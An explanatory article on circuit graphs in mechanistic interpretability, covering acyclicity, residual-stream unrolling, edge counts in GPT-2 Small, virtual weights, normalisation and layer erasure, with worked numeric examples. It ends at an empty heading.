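# Circuit graphs of neural networks: acyclicity, residual connections and information flow

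## What is a circuit graph, and why is it acyclic?

A circuit graph is a diagram of part of the computation inside a neural network. Its nodes represent parts of the network, and its arrows show which parts feed into which others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal computations. They draw circuit graphs to show which few parts of a large model account for a particular behaviour. Most published examples describe transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

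A typical circuit graph comes from studying how GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, continues the text "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) represented the model as a graph of about 32,000 edges. Their search algorithm kept 68 edges as the circuit for this behaviour, all of which earlier manual work had already found. How much these edges explain depends on what the nodes and edges stand for.

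### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a numbered position. It turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. At each position, the model then keeps a running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. This sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

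Each layer adds to the stream twice, once from a set of attention heads and once from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. The usual jargon has components "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it. Reading means multiplying the stream's vector by a matrix of weights, and writing means adding the result of the component's calculation back in. After the last layer the model converts the stream at each position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's best guess at what comes next.

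An attention head moves information from one position to another in two parts, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends. It computes a query vector at the destination position and a key vector at every position the head can draw on, compares the query with each key, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. The OV circuit determines what the head copies. It computes a value vector at each source position, averages the value vectors using the weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the product to the destination's stream.

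Because of this separation, in a model with a single layer of attention, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The attention weights depend on "keep" paired with "in" or "at", but the copied information depends only on "keep", so the head can't favor "mind" specifically after "in".

An MLP applies the same non-linear function to each position separately, so it doesn't move information between positions. It multiplies the residual stream at each position by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry of the result, and then multiplies by a second matrix. The entries of the vector between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons.

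### From network to graph

A computational graph represents a calculation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) defines it as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), meaning that every edge has a direction and no path along the edges returns to its starting node. Each node is an operation with one or more inputs and a single output. An edge from u to v means that v takes u's output as an input.

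For example, suppose a calculation takes an input x and computes a = 2x, b = x + a and y = a × b. Its graph has four nodes and five edges: x→a, x→b, a→b, a→y and b→y. When x = 3, the nodes have the values a = 6, b = 9 and y = 54.

A circuit is a subgraph that somebody claims to account for one behaviour. Shi and colleagues define it as the input and output nodes and some subset of the edges that link them. This subgraph can't yet run, because removing edges leaves some nodes without inputs they need. If we delete the edge a→b from the toy graph, for example, b lacks one of its two inputs. Ablation supplies a stand-in value for whatever the circuit leaves out. The value may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from a corrupted prompt that resembles the original but lacks the feature of interest. In the year-completion task, Shi and colleagues replace a war that began in 1973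 with one that began in 1901, so the sentence stays intact but no longer favours high numbers as completions. In the toy graph, putting zero on the edge a→b gives b = 3. The edge a→y still carries 6, so y = 18.

Circuit faithfulness measures how closely the circuit, run in this way, reproduces the full model's output. Shi and colleagues define it as an average over the prompts of a task, for example the average of

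$$|s(M(x), y) - s(C(x), y)|$$

where M is the model, C the circuit, y here the correct answer and s a score for the task. A low number means a faithful circuit. Conmy and colleagues compare the two output probability distributions instead. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, use two measures: a "soft" one, which divides the circuit's score by the model's, and a "hard" one, which checks whether both rank the same token first. These can disagree. A circuit may pick the right token while getting the model's confidence badly wrong, so a claim that a circuit is faithful means little until one knows the measure and the stand-in values.

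### Choosing the nodes

The same network can be represented by many circuit graphs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes two extremes. At one, a single node contains the whole model, which is correct but explains nothing. At the other, each neuron has its own node, which makes each operation simple but the graph enormous.

Most work uses nodes of intermediate size. Shi and colleagues use attention heads and whole MLP layers. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) also treats each MLP as one node, but by default splits every head into four nodes, for its query, key, value and output. Haklay and colleagues keep each head whole and give it three incoming edges from each earlier component, one each for query, key and value. Splitting either the head or its incoming edges lets the graph distinguish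 a component that changes where a head attends from one that changes what it copies, which a single edge into the head could not do.

Other papers use features as nodes. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the activations that they treat as a single interpretable variable. A common way to obtain features is to train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a vector of activations as a small number of active units out of a very large set. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that feature graphs have so many nodes that intervening on them one by one becomes impractical.

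Researchers choose which units of the network to treat as nodes before they search for a circuit, so the search can return only those units. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a reinforcement-learning agent to find circuits, lists this choice as a step done once per behaviour, before any pruning.

The choice of nodes can greatly change how much of a circuit is shared across a task's prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, once with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with individual MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208). Each prompt's circuit was the top-scoring 10% of nodes, and a task's circuit was the set of nodes that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits. With one of their two scoring methods, the task's circuit covered a median 88.6% of each prompt's circuit when the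 nodes were heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were neurons.

The coarse circuits did much worse on a test of task specificity. Under the same scoring method, ablating a task's own coarse circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. Ablating a neuron circuit harmed its own task far more than other tasks. Someone who looked only at the coarse graphs would therefore conclude that the model solves a task the same way every time with general-purpose parts, while someone who looked only at neurons would conclude nearly the opposite, even though the models and tasks were the same. Findings about how modular a network is should probably always state what was counted as a node.

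#### One node for each position, or one for all

An attention head operates at every token position, and a graph can represent it with one node for all positions or a separate node for each. Automatic methods have mostly used one node for all positions. Haklay and colleagues argue that using a single node loses real structure, and show two ways this happens.

Suppose one edge has importance scores of +100 and −100 at two positions, while another scores 1 and 3. Summing over positions gives the first edge 0 and the second 4, so cancellation puts the most important edge in the graph at the bottom of the ranking. The opposite error is overestimation, where an edge that scores 1.5 at both positions totals 3 and ranks above an edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at the other.

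To see how often this occurs in practice, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 Small on a task where the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They compared a ranking that cancellation can affect with one that it can't. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their entries, while lists made by the same method on different subsets of the data differed in only 3.9%. The same comparison for overestimation gave 17.5% and 3.6%. Most of the top edges therefore survive merging, but the errors are well above noise and affect the edges that matter most.

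Their alternative gives every component a node at every position and adds crossing edges. These run from a head at one position to the same head at a later one and represent attention's keys, queries and values. On the year-completion task, circuits in this graph matched the faithfulness of merged circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges, partly because a merged circuit must include an edge at all positions or at none.

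The finer graph is harder to use. For the Mary-and-John task, it averages about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 Small and 25.7 million in the larger Llama-3-8B. Prompts also differ in length, so "position 7" can mean different things in different prompts. Haklay and colleagues therefore group tokens into labelled spans, such as the subject or the first year, and treat each span as one position. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, because otherwise a crossing edge would point forwards in one prompt and backwards in another. They therefore had to split the Mary-and-John prompts into two datasets, according to which name comes first.

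### Why no path returns to its start

One forward pass, a single run from input tokens to logits, is a finite sequence of operations. If we number the operations in the order the computer carries them out, every edge runs from a lower number to a higher one, because an operation can use only values that already exist. The numbers therefore rise along any path, so no path can return to its starting point. The heads of one layer run in parallel, but none of them uses another's output, so we can number them in any order.

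Acyclicity is thus a property of a single forward pass, so it needs no experiment to establish and training cannot change it. It does not automatically hold for a model that generates text by feeding each new token back in as input, since that takes many passes. Merging nodes carelessly can also create cycles in the graph. For example, if one node contains the attention heads of all layers and another contains all the MLPs, arrows will run both ways between them.

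Acyclicity is useful mainly because it gives every intervention exactly one outcome. In the toy graph with x = 3, setting a to 1 makes b and y both equal 4, while x stays at 3 because nothing upstream of a depends on a. Equations with loops don't guarantee this. For example, "p = q + 1, q = p" has no solution, and "p = q, q = p" has infinitely many. Sun and Toneva build the guarantee of a single outcome into their formal account of circuits, in which each input determines a unique value for every variable.

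Researchers can also use the order of the nodes to recompute the effects of an intervention. They keep the old values of everything upstream and recalculate everything downstream once, in sequence. To run a circuit in this order, Shi and colleagues first run the model on the corrupted prompt and store all the activations. They then work through the circuit on the original prompt up to the output, inserting a stored value wherever an edge is missing.

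Paths in a finite acyclic graph are finite in number, so one can list them. Elhage and colleagues do this algebraically for a transformer with a single layer of attention and no MLPs. They multiply out the product of its layers into a sum with one term per path from input to output: a direct path from embedding to logits, and one path through each head. A model with twelve heads has thirteen terms. (The terms are linear in the tokens only if one holds the attention weights at the values they took on the prompt in question.)

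The ACDC algorithm of Conmy and colleagues also traces paths, but backwards, sorting the nodes from output to input. At each node it removes the incoming edges one at a time and checks how far the output distribution moves away from the full model's. If the change stays below a chosen threshold, the algorithm leaves the edge out permanently. By the time it reaches a node, it has already processed every node that this one feeds into. However, the graph does not determine the order in which to test a node's parents, and in one of their experiments that order affected the result.

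### What an arrow may mean

An arrow from u to v in a circuit graph may stand for any of four claims:

- A wire exists: v takes u's output as an input. One can read this off the architecture without running the model.
- The activations of u and v vary together over some set of prompts.
- Changing u changes v, or changes the model's output by way of v.
- u carries information about something to v, for instance which of two names occurred twice in the sentence.

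Whether a wire joins two components, whether their activations are correlated, and whether one affects the other are separate questions. Two heads in the same layer have no wire between them, yet their activations may rise and fall together because both respond to the same earlier token. A wire from u to v may have no effect if v's weights cancel whatever u supplies. If u has the same output on every prompt in the dataset, that output carries no information about which prompt is present, but overwriting it may still disrupt v's calculation.

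Authors often switch between these readings of an edge, sometimes within a page. Shi and colleagues define an edge as a wire. *MechRL* describes edges as "connections", *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) as "interactions", and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* as "activation flow". Barez and colleagues define edges very broadly, as representing "information flow or transformation". Haklay and colleagues introduce the whole graph as a representation of information flow, say in the next sentence that its edges represent connections, and require in an appendix that one node directly affect the other's output.

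The looseness does little harm as long as everyone remembers which test an edge has passed, but that is easy to forget. Li and Subramani describe edges as the flow of information between components, but their procedure scores only nodes and then keeps the full graph's edges between the selected nodes. It doesn't test individual edges, so each edge in the circuit shows only that a connection exists.

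## How do residual connections enter the graph, and what does that assume?

In a simple layered network, each layer takes its input only from the layer before it, so the graph is a chain. In a transformer, all components share the residual stream, so the usual graph has an edge from each component to every later one.

Diagrams of transformers tend to show the residual stream as a vertical line, with arrows that leave it, pass through a block and come back. These arrows don't form a loop, though they look like one, because the block's input is the state of the stream before the addition and its output contributes to the state after it. If we call these two states $r_0$ and $r_1$, and the block $f$, then $r_1 = r_0 + f(r_0)$. One route from $r_0$ to $r_1$ runs through $f$, and the other, the residual connection, skips it. The residual connection runs forward, so it can't close a cycle as long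 as no layer runs twice in the same pass.

### Unrolling the stream

To see how the stream turns into a graph, suppose it holds a single number, starting at x = 1, and two blocks read it and add to it in turn. The first block computes f(r) = r and the second computes g(r) = −r/2, where r is the number the block reads. First f reads 1 and adds 1, which brings the stream to 2. Then g reads 2 and adds −1, which brings the stream back to 1, and this is the output.

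To unroll the stream, we replace each of its states with the sum that produced it. The input to g is x + f(x), so

$$\text{output} = x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))$$

The stream has now disappeared as a separate object. The graph has four nodes (x, f, g and the output) and six edges: x→f, x→g, x→output, f→g, f→output and g→output. Four paths lead from x to the output:

| Path | Value |
|---|---|
| x → output | 1 |
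| x → f → output | 1 |
| x → g → output | −0.5 |
| x → f → g → output | −0.5 |

Because g is linear, it acts on each part of its input separately, and the four values add up to the output of 1.

If we replace g with ReLU(r − 1.5), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, the graph keeps the same six edges. The new g receives 2 and adds 0.5, so the output is 2.5. But the paths through g no longer have values of their own. Each of x and f supplies 1 to g, and g would have returned zero if it had received only one of them, so we can't say how much of the 0.5 came from each.

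Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive a general version of this for smooth functions. Suppose two edges enter the same component, and an intervention changes the vectors they carry by small amounts $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$. The effect of making both changes differs from the sum of their separate effects by approximately

$$\Delta m_1^{\top} Q \, \Delta m_2$$

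where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the task score with respect to the component's input. If the score is simply r², for instance, then Q is 2. Two contributions of 1 each give a score of 4 together but 1 each alone, and the missing 2 is this cross term. When Q is zero, as in a linear network, edges have separate effects. Otherwise a score for one edge depends partly on what arrives along the others.

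### Counting edges and paths

The same substitution works for a full transformer. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of layer i as

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big)$$

where $y_0$ is the embedding. Every term in the brackets becomes an edge into layer i. If we split each attention layer into its heads, we leave out edges between heads of the same layer.

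GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP. With one node per head, the graph has 158 nodes: the embedding, 144 heads, 12 MLPs and the output. Every earlier component sends a head three edges, for its query, key and value. An MLP gets one edge from every earlier component, including the heads of its own layer. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, give the total for B layers of H heads as

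$$\big[(H+1)B + 1\big] + \sum_{i=0}^{B-1}\Big\{3H\big[(H+1)i+1\big] + \big[(H+1)i+1+H\big]\Big\}$$

The term $(H+1)i+1$ counts the components that have already written to the stream when a layer begins. For GPT-2 Small it starts at 1, for the embedding alone, and rises by 13 with each layer:

| Layer | Earlier writers | Edges into heads | Edges into MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36 | 13 | 49 |
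| 2 | 14 | 504 | 26 | 530 |
| 3 | 27 | 972 | 39 | 1,011 |
| 4 | 40 | 1,440 | 52 | 1,492 |
| 5 | 53 | 1,908 | 65 | 1,973 |
| 6 | 66 | 2,376 | 78 | 2,454 |
| 7 | 79 | 2,844 | 91 | 2,935 |
| 8 | 92 | 3,312 | 104 | 3,416 |
| 9 | 105 | 3,780 | 117 | 3,897 |
| 10 | 118 | 4,248 | 130 | 4,378 |
| 11 | 131 | 4,716 | 143 | 4,859 |
| 12 | 144 | 5,184 | 156 | 5,340 |
| Output | 157 | | | 157 |
| **Sum** | | **31,320** | **1,014** | **32,491** |

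About 96% of the edges end at attention heads. A large model with B layers of H heads each has close to 1.5 × H² × B² edges, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of edges. CodeLlama-13B, with 40 layers of 40 heads, has 3.88 million edges by this count, matching the figure Bhaskar and colleagues report. Using separate nodes for every token position multiplies the number of edges again, by about 18 in the GPT-2 Small graphs that Haklay and colleagues built from Mary-and-John prompts.

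Most of these edges may be irrelevant to any one behaviour. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) unrolled a two-layer transformer trained to predict the next state in a random sequence. Treating each attention layer as one block with three inputs gives a graph of 23 edges. They replaced the vector on each edge in turn with its average and measured how much the prediction changed. Early in training, the model predicts from how often each state has appeared so far in the sequence. The circuit for this runs mainly from the first attention block through the first MLP to the output. The embedding of the current state plays essentially no role, even though it has a direct edge to every later component.

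However, removing long skip edges can greatly reduce a circuit's accuracy. Wei and colleagues tried cutting residual connections to save memory while searching for circuits in HuBERT, a speech model. With all edges available, their circuit for distinguishing 24 consonants reached 79.4% accuracy on test data. Cutting the residual connections into queries, keys and values lowered this to 71.3%, and also cutting those into the MLPs lowered it to 8.3%. On the easier task of distinguishing voiced from unvoiced consonants, the same cuts lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

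The number of paths grows much faster with depth than the number of edges. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, a path can skip the attention heads or enter one of twelve heads through one of three inputs, which gives 37 options. It can then enter or skip the MLP, which doubles the options to 74. Over twelve layers, this gives 74¹², or about 2.7 × 10²², paths through a graph of 32,491 edges. That is too many to test individually, so automatic methods mostly score edges or nodes.

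#### Residual networks as collections of paths

The idea of unrolling a residual network into paths is older than transformer circuits. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed that such a network is a collection of many shallower ones, and studied the effect of deleting parts of it. Deleting one block makes a residual network only somewhat worse, whereas deleting a layer from a plain network ruins its performance, because every path in a plain network runs through every layer. *Multi-Residual Networks*, published later that year, counts 2ⁿ paths through n blocks, half of which remain after one block is deleted.

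Paths also vary in length. The number of paths through exactly k of the n blocks is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$, so most paths go through about half the blocks. Veit and colleagues found that in a 110-layer network, most of the gradient (the signal that training uses to adjust the weights) came from shorter paths, only 10 to 34 layers deep.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, accept the intuition but call the comparison with an ensemble inexact. The members of an ordinary ensemble have their own parameters, whereas the paths of a residual network share theirs. A path through two blocks also isn't simply one block applied to the output of the other. If we multiply each block's output by a number λ before adding it to the stream, their expansion of the network begins

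$$R(z) = z + \lambda \sum_i F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F'_j(z)\,F_i(z) + \dots$$

The last term shown uses $F'_j(z)$, the slope of the later block at the original input z. Further terms need higher derivatives.

For the linear two-block example with λ = 1, the expansion gives exactly the four path values in the table above. In the ReLU version, the new g is flat at zero around the original input of 1, so its value and all its derivatives are zero there and the expansion gives an output of 2. The true output is 2.5, because f pushes the stream past the point where g switches on. The expansion would be correct for λ below one half, where f's push is too small to switch g on. Path values in a nonlinear network therefore depend on where one measures the slopes, and one cannot cut out a path and run it as a separate small network.

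### Virtual weights

An edge between two distant components assumes that the later one can separate the earlier one's output from the sum. The addition is exact, but the later component receives only the total. If one earlier component adds 3 along some direction and another adds −3, the two contributions cancel and the later component can read neither, though the graph still has an edge from each.

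What a reader can pick out depends on the weights at both ends. Let $W_O$ be the matrix through which the earlier component writes and $W_I$ the one through which the later component reads. Elhage and colleagues call the product

$$W_I W_O$$

the virtual weights between the two components. It acts like a direct connection, even if twenty layers lie in between. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and a neuron writes along (1, 0). A later neuron that reads along (0.6, 0.8) has a virtual weight of 0.6 from it. One that reads along (0, 1) has a virtual weight of zero, so the direct edge between them carries nothing.

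The residual stream is too small to give every pair of communicating components its own directions. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, but they share a 768-dimensional stream with the attention heads. Directions therefore have to overlap, so most pairs of components have some virtual weight between them, even if that connection serves no purpose.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how far these overlaps differ from accident. For a writer with matrix W and a reader with matrix R, the coupling coefficient is

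$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

where the bars denote the root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0, when the reader can't detect anything the writer adds, to 1. If the two matrices had random orientations, C² would average 1/d in a stream of d dimensions. Across seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, 70–89% of pairs of heads lay far from this chance level. Some were strongly coupled, while others were coupled less than chance would produce, as though training had steered them apart.

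These couplings are relevant to behaviour. Wang pooled them over all heads and identified a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Deleting it removed 82–96% of six models' ability to copy a token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. However, the map is computed from the weights alone, so it shows which channels a model could use, and a given channel may go unused on every prompt in a dataset.

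Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, look for the channels in use on a single prompt. They split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, and split what an attention head can read into directions taken from the matrix that compares queries with keys. They then remove component-direction pairs until the head stops attending to the chosen token. In most cases a single direction per edge was enough. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, the resulting graphs averaged 154 edges. Each edge shows which part of the earlier component's output affected where the head attended, not just that the stream connects the two.

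#### Large weights that do nothing useful

Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives a reason to be cautious about reading a circuit directly from the largest virtual weights. It examines a one-layer transformer without normalisation, where each route through the residual stream is a fixed product of matrices. Written out in full, the model's 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million, mostly virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and logits.

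The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse. It appears to be a by-product of fitting too many connections into too few dimensions. Other paths usually outweigh it, so it does little harm.

Weights like this were common. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss (its prediction error, measured in nats) by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Size was a poor guide to which weights to remove, since helpful and harmful ones occurred at every magnitude. In other examples, though, the largest weights were the expected ones, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to Chinese characters.

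#### Contributions that cancel

Cancellation in the residual stream also affects how many edges seem to matter. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture and traced the input of its neurons back to earlier components. Accounting for 90% of a neuron's input takes many thousands of components if each contribution is measured against the sum of all absolute values, but only about a dozen if it is measured against the net sum, because most of the others cancel out.

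Counting against the net could mislead if the parts that cancel had some other effect, so Oskin tested the corresponding count at the model's output. When he kept eight components at one token position and zeroed every other neuron and attention channel there, the model still predicted the same token. Keeping eight random components instead preserved none of 115 predictions. The eight components are not a complete circuit, because he left the components at all other positions intact, and these could still supply them with information.

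### Normalisation ties the contributions together

Nothing so far has allowed for normalisation. In most current transformers, a component doesn't read the raw stream but a rescaled copy of it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task, gives the formula for layer normalisation as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

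where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the vector's entries. A learned linear map follows. Subtracting the average is linear, so it poses no problem for splitting the stream into contributions. The divisor does, because every component that has written to the stream affects it.

Suppose the stream has four entries. Component A adds (3, −3, 0, 0) and component B adds (0, 0, 4, −4). The divisor is √50, or about 7.07, so a reader that reads only the first entry receives 3/7.07 = 0.42. Without B, the divisor would be √18, or about 4.24, and the reader would receive 0.71. B reduces A's contribution by 40% without writing to the first entry, so the reader depends on B even though it has no virtual weight from B.

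Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their equations because, "up to a variable scaling", one can merge it into the neighbouring weights. This is correct, but the scaling varies because it depends on the other contributions. A common remedy, used in attribution graphs, is to freeze the divisor at its value in the original run, so that contributions add up exactly. However, if one removed B, the frozen calculation would still assign A a contribution of 0.42, while the model itself would give 0.71.

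How much this matters probably depends on the size of the intervention. Intervening on one head, out of 157 components that write to the stream, usually changes the stream's length only a little. Removing nearly all of a model's edges, as circuit searches do, could change it a lot. This is one argument for replacing the removed edges with activations from a corrupted prompt instead of zeros. Bhaskar and colleagues do so because it keeps the summed activations close to those the model normally produces. They also store each component's output and compute a separate sum for each input, instead of using one shared stream, so that different components can receive different edges.

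### When later components erase earlier ones

In the linear two-block example, g removes half of what is in the stream. The output of f reaches the final sum with coefficient 1 along its direct edge and −0.5 through g, so half of it remains. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of something similar in trained models. Some neurons had nearly opposite input and output weights, so they read a direction and write its negative. The researchers suggested that these neurons free up room in the stream for later components, a role they called memory management.

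Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model. They followed the output of one head in the first layer through the stream. If b is the head's output and a is the stream at some later point, their projection ratio

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

measures how much of b is still there. It stood near 1 until the third attention layer and then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, together removing about 90% of the original output.

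To test whether the six heads were responding to the earlier head, the researchers subtracted that head's output from the vectors the six heads copy from. The erasure almost stopped, and the ratio stayed at 0.91. Erasure in this model is thus a learned response to the output of a particular head.

This can mislead anyone who judges a component by its direct edge to the output. Direct logit attribution multiplies the component's output by the matrix that produces the logits and ignores everything in between. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the method credits the first-layer head with favouring "bottom" over "top". Feeding the head unrelated text left this credit unchanged, so the head wasn't responding to the content of the prompt. Later heads were cancelling most of what it wrote. Janiak and colleagues studied only one such head in one small model, and they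 leave open how common the pattern is.

Recent evidence suggests that partial erasure is widespread in larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that pairs of layers add to the stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. If two neighbouring layers add vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one added.

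That is unlikely to be chance, because two random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B would almost never reach even −0.1. The pattern is also learned. It was missing from an OLMo model 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The next layer fully corrected some directions and reinforced others, which the researchers interpret as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing those that don't fit.

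Comparing whole stream vectors would hide all this. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that in Llama 3.1 70B the stream vectors of neighbouring layers are almost parallel, with similarities often close to 1. Stream vectors in transformers tend to point in a narrow range of directions, so two of them look alike even when the later layer has undone part of what the earlier one added.

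Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. Much circuit research uses GPT-2 Small, so it may overstate how long a component's output lasts in the stream. Early outputs can fade even without layer-by-layer correction. In Oskin's model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, a vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end, while one added in the last third kept up to eight tenths.

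An output can also remain in the stream after the model no longer needs it. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) tests this in small two-layer transformers that sort sequences. Once the first MLP had read the first attention layer's output, removing that output from the stream did not change the model's decisions, because the MLP's own output already contained what later components needed. But the model still needed the first MLP's output at the end, after the whole second layer had read it. The model therefore depended on the long skip edges from the first MLP but not on those from the first attention layer, although both components have the same kinds of edges.

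### Other ways to build the stream

The edges in the unrolled graph described so far are specific to one design, in which attention comes first, the MLP takes the result as input, and both simply add their outputs to the stream.

The GPT-NeoX family, which includes the Pythia models, runs attention and the MLP in parallel. Oskin gives the rule as

$$x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)) + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x))$$

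where FFN is another name for the MLP. The MLP can't use what the heads of its own layer have just written, so those edges disappear. In a model with GPT-2 Small's dimensions, that removes 144 edges out of 32,491, less than half a percent. It has a far greater effect on paths, because a path can now enter a head or the MLP in each layer but not both. The number of options per layer falls from 74 to 38, and the total number of paths falls by a factor of about 3,000. A circuit that goes from a head to an MLP in the same layer of GPT-2 needs at least two layers in a Pythia model.

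The original 2017 transformer normalised the stream after each addition, so that $r_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{LN}(r_\ell + F(r_\ell))$. The skip path therefore doesn't carry earlier outputs forward unchanged. Each block rescales everything written before it, using a divisor that depends on the other contributions. One can still unroll the stream, but an edge from an early component to a late one then represents a chain of rescalings, one per block, instead of a plain copy.

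Some newer models, such as OLMo 2, normalise the output of each attention layer and MLP before adding it to the residual stream. This leaves the skip path intact, but it divides the outputs of all heads in a layer by the same number, which is computed from their sum. Each head's contribution therefore depends on the other heads in its layer, even though the graph has no edges between them.

Residual networks can also work without normalisation. Dherin and Munn argue that deep ones need it because the growing number of paths makes the output explode, and that multiplying every block's output by a small constant also prevents this. With a factor of 1/n for n blocks, they could train networks of thousands of layers without normalisation, though a factor nearer 1/√n gave better accuracy. In such a network, the contributions are not divided by a shared quantity. The scaling also shrinks long paths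 most. With a factor of one half in the linear two-block example, the path through f alone contributes 0.5, the path through g alone −0.25 and the path through both −0.125, which gives an output of 1.125.

Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance introduced in 2024, replace the single residual stream with several parallel copies. Learned weights determine how each block combines the copies into its input, how it spreads its output over them, and how the copies mix with one another between blocks. The graph stays acyclic and still has an edge from each component to every later one. However, the strength of an edge now depends on all the mixing along the way, so virtual weights have to include that mixing as well as the writer's and the reader's matrices.

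Suppose a component writes 1 to the first of two copies of the residual stream and 0 to the second, and at every layer each copy keeps 90% of its content and exchanges 10% with the other. After ten layers the copies hold about 0.55 and 0.45, so a component that reads the second copy receives nearly as much as one that reads the first. The total stays at 1 because the mixing weights are non-negative and each row and column of them adds up to 1. DeepSeek built this restriction into a version of hyper-connections that it published at the end of 2025. Without it, repeated mixing can amplify an early output or make it fade, even if no component erases it. Some versions also compute the mixing weights from the stream. In those versions, one can separate the contributions only by freezing the mixing weights as well as the divisors and attention patterns.

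## When do cycles appear, and what does unrolling them cost?

The graph of a single pass has no cycles as long as each layer's components have their own nodes. Cycles appear when one node stands for computation steps at several depths or times.

Suppose feature C is active in layers 1 and 3, feature D is active in layers 2 and 4, and each activation produces one half as strong in the next layer. If C starts at 1, the four activations are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the graph is a chain. If we draw both copies of C as one node and both copies of D as another, the graph has a cycle, with an arrow from C to D and another from D to C, even though the network hasn't changed.

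The merged graph also gives wrong values. Its equations, C = 1 + D/2 and D = C/2, have the solution C = 1.33 and D = 0.67. In the network, the copies of C add up to 1.25 and those of D to 0.625, because the chain stops after four layers, while the merged equations describe an endless chain. If each feature activated the next at full strength, the equations would become C = 1 + D and D = C, which have no solution, although the network would have four activations of 1. Interventions on the merged graph are also ambiguous. Setting C to zero in layer 1 makes every later activation zero, but setting it to zero in layer 3 leaves the D in layer 2 at 0.5.

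### Copenhagen and Denmark

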